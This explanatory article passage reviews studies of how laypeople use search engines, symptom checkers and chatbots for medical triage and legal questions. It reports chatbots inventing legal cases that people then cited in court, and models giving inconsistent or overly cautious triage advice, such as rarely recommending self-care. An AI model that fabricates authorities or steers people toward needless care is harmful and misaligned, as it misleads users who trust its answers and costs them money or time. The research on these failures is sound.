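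In that analysis, people who used at least one high-quality site had about 7.5 times the odds of a correct diagnosis, compared with people who used only low-quality sites, but the margin of error is very wide, from about 1.9 to 30 times. The unadjusted results also don't rise steadily with quality, since 52% of people were right with only low-quality sites, 34% with medium-quality ones and 64% with high-quality ones. The right diagnosis may also lead people to better sites, because someone who has already come across the word "xanthelasma" can search for it and find a page by eye doctors.

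The share of participants who considered the condition severe was about 34% both before and after searching. Participants who found the right diagnosis did not differ from the rest in this respect.

### How a symptom checker works

A symptom checker is an app or website that asks about symptoms, lists possible causes and advises on how urgently to seek care. The user doesn't have to word a query or know which details matter, as long as the program asks about them. Some programs follow fixed rules, often taken from the guidelines that nurses use on triage hotlines. Others calculate probabilities, and an example with invented numbers shows how:

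1. A woman reports pain in one calf. Out of 100 people with this complaint, suppose 90 have a strained muscle and 10 have a blood clot.
2. The program asks something that separates the two causes, such as whether the calf is swollen. Suppose 10% of strains and 70% of clots cause swelling.
3. She says yes. Only 9 of the 90 people with strains and 7 of the 10 with clots would say the same, so the probability of a clot rises from 10% to 7/16, or about 44%.
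4. The program lists a strain first and a clot second.
5. It advises her to see a doctor the same day, because a clot can be dangerous even when it isn't the most likely cause.

A real program covers many more causes and includes many more questions. It handles the query, the sources and much of the reasoning, but it still depends on the user's observations. If the woman's calf is slightly swollen but she answers that it isn't, the program's estimate of the probability of a clot falls to under 4%, and its advice may be to rest the leg.

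Outsiders can rarely check how an app reaches its advice. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. Only 6 of the 14 studies of apps gave any information about how the apps worked, and none gave enough detail for researchers to examine the underlying data.

### Apps, language models and unaided laypeople

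In the studies Kopka and colleagues reviewed, the triage accuracy of individual apps ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Language models ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%, and average accuracy for laypeople ranged from 47.3% to 62.4%. The range for laypeople excludes the 74.5% from the US study, presumably because the review used a stricter score that counts only the exact level of care as correct.

An app can be much better or much worse than its user, but part of the spread in scores comes from differences between the studies. One app, Symptomate, scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. The studies used between two and six levels of urgency, and fewer levels make it easier to be right by chance. The best score, 90.0% for Doctorlink, comes from a single study, and app developers paid for some of the research. Most studies used invented, clear-cut cases instead of the vaguer complaints that people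 bring to an app.

Accuracy depends heavily on how urgent the cases are:

| Care needed | Apps | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| A doctor, but not an emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

On average, laypeople identify emergencies about as well as the tools do. Both are bad at recognising when no doctor is needed, and the language models hardly ever recommended staying at home.

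The mix of cases can therefore decide which of them scores highest. If a third of the cases fall into each row, these averages give the language models 57% and laypeople 58%. If 60% of the cases need an ordinary doctor's visit and the other two groups make up 20% each, the language models score 72% and laypeople 63%. This is only a rough illustration because the averages come from different studies, but it shows that a patient can learn little from a single accuracy figure. The models in these studies, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, are also several generations old.

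### What people do with the advice

People don't have to follow a tool's advice, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps them. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how people decide with a tool's advice in a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 cases written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care. They then saw advice from either Ada, one of the better symptom checkers, or ChatGPT, and chose again.

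| | Ada: before | Ada: after | ChatGPT: before | ChatGPT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor's visit | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Random assignment gives this trial an advantage over the US study. Both groups answered twice, so reconsidering their answers can't by itself explain why the group using Ada improved and the group using ChatGPT didn't.

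Participants scored poorly before they saw any advice. The results imply that about 52% of them had a case that called for an ordinary doctor's visit, so giving that answer every time would have scored about 52%. Participants did hardly better than this because they sent nearly everyone with a minor complaint to a doctor.

Ada's advantage came almost entirely from leading some participants to conclude that self-care was enough. ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious, so they missed even more of the self-care cases. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency equally, though a missed emergency can be fatal. Both groups seem to have become better at spotting emergencies, but neither improvement was statistically significant, and the percentages suggest that only about 22 people in each group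 had an emergency case.

Ada alone was right on 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%. Participants were right 64.5% of the time after using it, which was better than they had done unaided but worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Raters who checked AI answers on the web also did slightly worse than if they had simply accepted them.

Kopka and colleagues conclude that people are good at making up for a tool's mistakes. They report that 21 of the 29 people who started with the right answer and got wrong advice from Ada kept their answer. But some of the counts behind this conclusion can't be correct. The paper lists 170 people who were wrong at first and received correct advice from Ada, although only about 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first. It also gives 38 out of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. The conclusion may still be right, but confirming it would require reanalyzing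 the data, which the researchers have made public.

The participants also saw only a screenshot of Ada's advice. Three members of the research team had entered each case into the app, and the screenshot showed the result that most of them got. A patient using the app would have to answer its questions herself, and small differences in her answers can change the advice.

The same researchers interviewed 24 people who did use the tools. People who felt sure of their own judgment saw little reason to look anything up, much like the 34 in the Dutch study. Others found the advice confusing. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. People who couldn't reconcile the advice with their own view often decided to see a doctor quickly, which is safe but adds to doctors' workload.

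Some users also misread probabilities. After Ada showed that 4 out of 100 people with these symptoms had an ankle fracture, one participant said he would "go with the most likely" cause. Choosing the most likely cause is sensible for diagnosis, but someone who used that rule for triage would keep the woman with the swollen calf at home.

### Recognising a correct suggestion

The trial in Germany left out the conversation with the chatbot, and that conversation turned out to be a weak point in a larger British trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten detailed medical scenarios. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Everyone listed the conditions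 they had considered and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of success were about 1.76 times as high as those of the people using the models, which implies a success rate of somewhat under half. All groups chose the right level of care in roughly 43% of cases, a score of only about 0.29 after correcting for guessing among five options.

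Bean and colleagues traced part of the loss to what people told the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read, the user's first message left out important information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people gave the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had made a correct suggestion. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so at least a quarter of the time people were shown a correct answer and didn't use it. Participants had to judge these suggestions much as a rater would. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given 34.0%, so people's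 own judgment added very little.

Their task was hard because several serious conditions can cause a sudden headache, and a layperson may not know which detail rules one out. Symptom checkers and web searches also give people a list of possible causes, so the same difficulty probably limits how much those tools help.

Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, whereas the Germans mostly erred towards too much care. The mix of cases could explain this difference without any difference between nationalities. Someone who misjudges a case that needs an ambulance can only choose too little care, and someone who misjudges a self-care case can only choose too much. The same people could therefore mostly underestimate urgency in a set with many serious cases and mostly overestimate it in a set with many minor ones.

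On their project page, Bean and colleagues say people are better off using online searches or their own judgment than a chatbot. The trial supports this for naming conditions, at least with these older models, but not for choosing the level of care. It also can't show how much searching helped, because some people in the control group searched and others relied on what they knew.

A trial in China was set up to compare more directly how much a search engine and a language model improve people's answers. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants judged one of 48 vignettes unaided, then again with either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The entry gives no results. The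 plan excludes people who finish in under three minutes with a search engine or under six with DeepSeek. If the two tools take about equally long to use, that rule would remove more of the hasty participants from the DeepSeek group and make the model look more helpful than it is.

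## Laypeople judging legal questions and legal answers

Unlike the symptoms of a heart attack, the law on dismissing an employee is quite different in Manchester and Chicago. Suppose a woman in Manchester loses her job after ten years, and her employer gives no reason. She searches for "can my employer fire me for no reason" and opens a page by an American law firm. It explains that most employment in the US is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal, such as her race.

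The page is accurate and she understands it, so she concludes that she has no claim. But in England, an employee with ten years' service can usually claim unfair dismissal, and her employer would have to show a tribunal that it had a fair reason. The time limit for claims is short and may pass before she discovers the mistake. Adding "England" to her query would probably have prevented it, but she would have had to realise that the answer depends on where she works.

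Legal information can also be out of date. In 2011, an employee in England generally needed one year's service to claim unfair dismissal, but people who started a job from April 2012 needed two. A page that was accurate in 2011 would have misled someone who started work in 2013 and lost the job after 18 months.

Other answers depend on facts that the person asking doesn't know are relevant. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put the same 18 questions to ChatGPT and to UK lawyers. In one, a landlord threatens to evict a tenant for keeping a dog. The contract bans pets, but the landlord had promised that a dog was fine. ChatGPT replied that spoken consent could change or waive the ban if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer thought this would be hard to argue, and pointed out that some contracts contain a clause allowing changes only in writing. The UK Supreme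 Court has confirmed that such clauses are binding. The tenant didn't say whether the contract had one, presumably because they didn't know it mattered.

Even a tenant who checked the contract would need to know how courts read the Law of Property Act 1925, which requires writing when someone creates or disposes of an interest in land. The lawyer suggested that agreeing to a dog does neither, because the tenant already has the lease. A layperson could find the Act within a minute but still not know whether a court would accept the lawyer's reading.

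### What students found when they looked up their rights

In a US survey in Stanford Law School's *Data on people's reliance on the Internet for legal problems* (2022), the internet was the most common place to seek help with legal problems, ahead of friends, lawyers and courts, although only 17% of respondents turned to it.

People have to see that they have a legal problem before they can search for the law. In *What makes a legal problem?*, Balmer, Denvir and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that the features of a dispute influence whether people see it as legal, and that people who do are more likely to use a lawyer. Someone who sees her dismissal as a quarrel with her manager might search for advice on difficult bosses and never come across the term "unfair dismissal".

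Catrina Denvir, then at University College London, recruited 100 undergraduates from a range of subjects and had them use the internet to answer questions about a hypothetical legal problem, according to Advicenow's *How successful are people at using the internet to find solutions*. She encouraged them to take their time and treat the problem as their own, but they typically searched for less than 10 minutes.

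The students gave significantly more correct answers after searching, though Advicenow doesn't report the size of the gain. Stanford Law School's *Is the Internet the place for legal help?* reports more of the early results. Before searching on the housing problem, the students had a poor idea of whether a landlord can evict a tenant without a court order or have employees remove the tenant. Their answers then improved across the board, but they were still unsure who may carry out an eviction.

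They spent less than a minute on the average page and relied on the top search results regardless of quality. Some preferred Yahoo Answers or eHow to more reliable sites, and some, like the woman in Manchester, used American pages.

The students also struggled to work out what to do next. They missed an urgent need to get advice, and after searching they put more emphasis on settling the matter informally. Talking to a landlord doesn't postpone a court date, though it is often a sensible first step.

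These undergraduates probably read and search better than most tenants, though a tenant facing a real eviction has more reason to persist. Denvir later extended the experiment to 208 students and concluded, more pessimistically, that reading legal information online doesn't directly improve people's knowledge of their rights or of how to handle the problem.

The Legal Education Foundation describes a survey in England and Wales in which only 20% of people correctly answered at least three of five questions about everyday legal problems.

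A good source can help. In a 2025 evaluation of Legal Choices, a legal information website, many of the 40 participants knew more after using it. But the evaluators had directed participants to the site, whereas Denvir's students had to find a source themselves.

### Official-looking sites and sites built for lawyers

Hagan (2016), in *The User Experience of the Internet as a Legal Help Service*, shows that trusting the top search result can cost people money. She read complaints about Immigration Direct, a private company that charged people for US immigration forms. One reviewer paid $149 for a green card renewal form that the government offered for free, then learned that the $450 government fee was still due.

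Many reviewers had searched for a phrase such as "renew green card", clicked on the first result and assumed that it was the government's site. From June 2013, the company's main page stated in large text that it wasn't affiliated with the government, but people who used the site later still made the same mistake. The reviews can't show how common the mistake was, because people who recognised that the company was private had no reason to complain. Still, they show that a prominent warning doesn't help people who have already assumed that they are on a government site.

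Laypeople also have trouble using official and professional sources. Hagan describes a study by Newman and Doherty in which lawyers and non-lawyers looked up points of law in online legal databases. The non-lawyers completed fewer tasks and ran into a difficulty about every four minutes, compared with every nine for lawyers. The databases used categories that made sense to lawyers, and non-lawyers who couldn't tell which one they needed sometimes chose at random.

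### Advice from a lawyer or from ChatGPT

A layperson who asks a chatbot instead of searching databases still has to judge the answer. Schneiders and colleagues tested how 288 UK adults respond to such answers. They based their 18 questions on real ones from Reddit's UK legal advice forum, covering traffic, planning and property law. One lawyer in each area wrote short answers, and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered the same questions.

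In two experiments, each participant saw nine pieces of advice from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated how confident they would feel acting on each one.

| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

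When people didn't know the source, they were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. This difference appeared in both experiments and is unlikely to be due to chance. When people knew the source, there was no significant difference, but the evidence that showing the source changed the result is weak. Average ratings were high in every case.

In a third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from the other source, they would have rated the lawyer's higher about 59% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing and not nearly accurate enough to rely on.

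Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complicated language for quality. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, versus 170) but scored as harder to read. The lawyers may also have made people less willing to act by stating their doubts. A tenant who learns that her argument is "hard to make" should feel less confident, so a lower rating can be a sign of good advice.

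ChatGPT and the lawyers sometimes recommended different actions. In one case, a council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and told the owner to build a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised the owner to comply and consult a specialist. The planning lawyer said the owner might not need permission, because the national rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Someone who felt confident acting on ChatGPT's answer might give up the fence unnecessarily.

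We can't tell from the ratings whether people preferred worse advice, because Schneiders and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of either source. We also can't assume that the lawyers' answers were correct. One person asked about a ticket that a father had received under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", which is not the name of any UK Act. ChatGPT accepted the name and described an obstruction offence. The lawyer assumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and a breach of local traffic rules. But section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 covers driving over the alcohol limit, a much more serious offence. Both answers may therefore have addressed the wrong charge, but confirming that would require seeing the ticket.

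Participants also judged quickly. The typical person in the first experiment finished in about 15 minutes, or less than 45 seconds per case, which is barely enough time to read the advice, so the results describe first impressions. More time might not have helped much, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers researched AI answers, including some on contract and evidence law, and did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

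### Cases that don't exist

Some people have filed legal arguments in court that a chatbot wrote and that cite cases it made up. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. The list had 1,600 entries from 35 countries in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of these, 1,492 came from the US, including 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers.

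The list depends partly on tips from readers, so some of its growth may reflect more reporting. It also contains a few mistakes. For an analysis published by Stanford CIS in October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn removed three of the 117 US entries listed as involving lawyers or their staff, because two concerned people representing themselves and one was a duplicate. These errors are too few to change the overall picture. But nobody knows how many filings used AI without including anything invented, so the list can't be used to work out how often AI use leads to invented material, or whether laypeople are more prone to this than lawyers.

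A separate Canadian count suggests that many invented cases are missing from such records. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions from January 2024 to March 10, 2026, and found 111 that mentioned a total of at least 211 non-existent cases. People representing themselves had filed the fake cases in 87 of the 111. In 54 of the decisions, the court didn't identify the fake citations. If all 211 came from the other 57, those decisions averaged about 3.7 each, and the same rate across all 111 would give roughly 410, not counting fakes that nobody noticed.

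### Why nobody looked them up

Checking that a case exists is among the easiest tasks in legal research. In *Beenshoof v. Chin*, a US court searched the major legal databases and the internet for a case that a self-represented plaintiff had cited, and couldn't find it. The plaintiff could have done the internet search too. Because free sources are incomplete, failing to find a case there is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the case was invented.

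Macintosh Zheng argues that a person without legal training has no reason to suspect a confident, well-formatted list of cases. Ontario requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic, but he expects people who don't know that AI invents cases to sign in good faith. This is plausible, but he infers it from court decisions without asking the litigants, and he is building a tool that checks citations.

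Ignorance can't explain every bad citation, because some people who file them have been told to check their sources or already know how. Charlotin's list includes a woman in Queensland who cited four invented cases after a tribunal had warned her to check her authorities. It also includes hundreds of American lawyers and a former solicitor in England, Bandla, who all knew how to check a citation. Bandla represented himself in an appeal, and his opponent couldn't locate at least 27 of the cases he cited. He denied using AI and said he had found them through Google, but he admitted he had never read the judgments. The court ordered him to pay about £24,700 in costs.

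An invented case can also look like exactly what the searcher hoped to find. In *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, the court became suspicious because the fake cases fitted the argument unusually well compared with the plaintiff's other citations. A judge knows that earlier cases rarely match so closely, but someone without that experience sees a close match as a successful search.

### Real cases that don't support the argument

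Confirming that a case exists doesn't show what it decided or whether it applies. An Israeli judge found that a self-represented party had cited one of the judge's own judgments for a quotation that wasn't in it. A layperson with access to the judgment could have discovered this by searching for the quoted words. The judge also found that the judgment didn't address the legal question at all, which is harder for a layperson to recognise when the subject sounds similar.

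Deleting fake citations doesn't remove this problem. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court held that this did not count as a correction. A reader looking only for fake citations would have found nothing wrong with the revised text.

The tenant with the dog could run into a similar problem with a real case. In 2016, the Court of Appeal decided in a dispute involving a company called Rock Advertising that a spoken agreement could change a contract despite a clause requiring changes to be in writing. The tenant could find that judgment, confirm that it is genuine and quote it accurately without knowing that the Supreme Court reversed it in 2018, in the ruling the property lawyer mentioned. Looking up the case's later history would reveal the reversal, but the dispute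 was about office space, so she would still have to judge how far the Supreme Court's ruling applies to the lease on her home.
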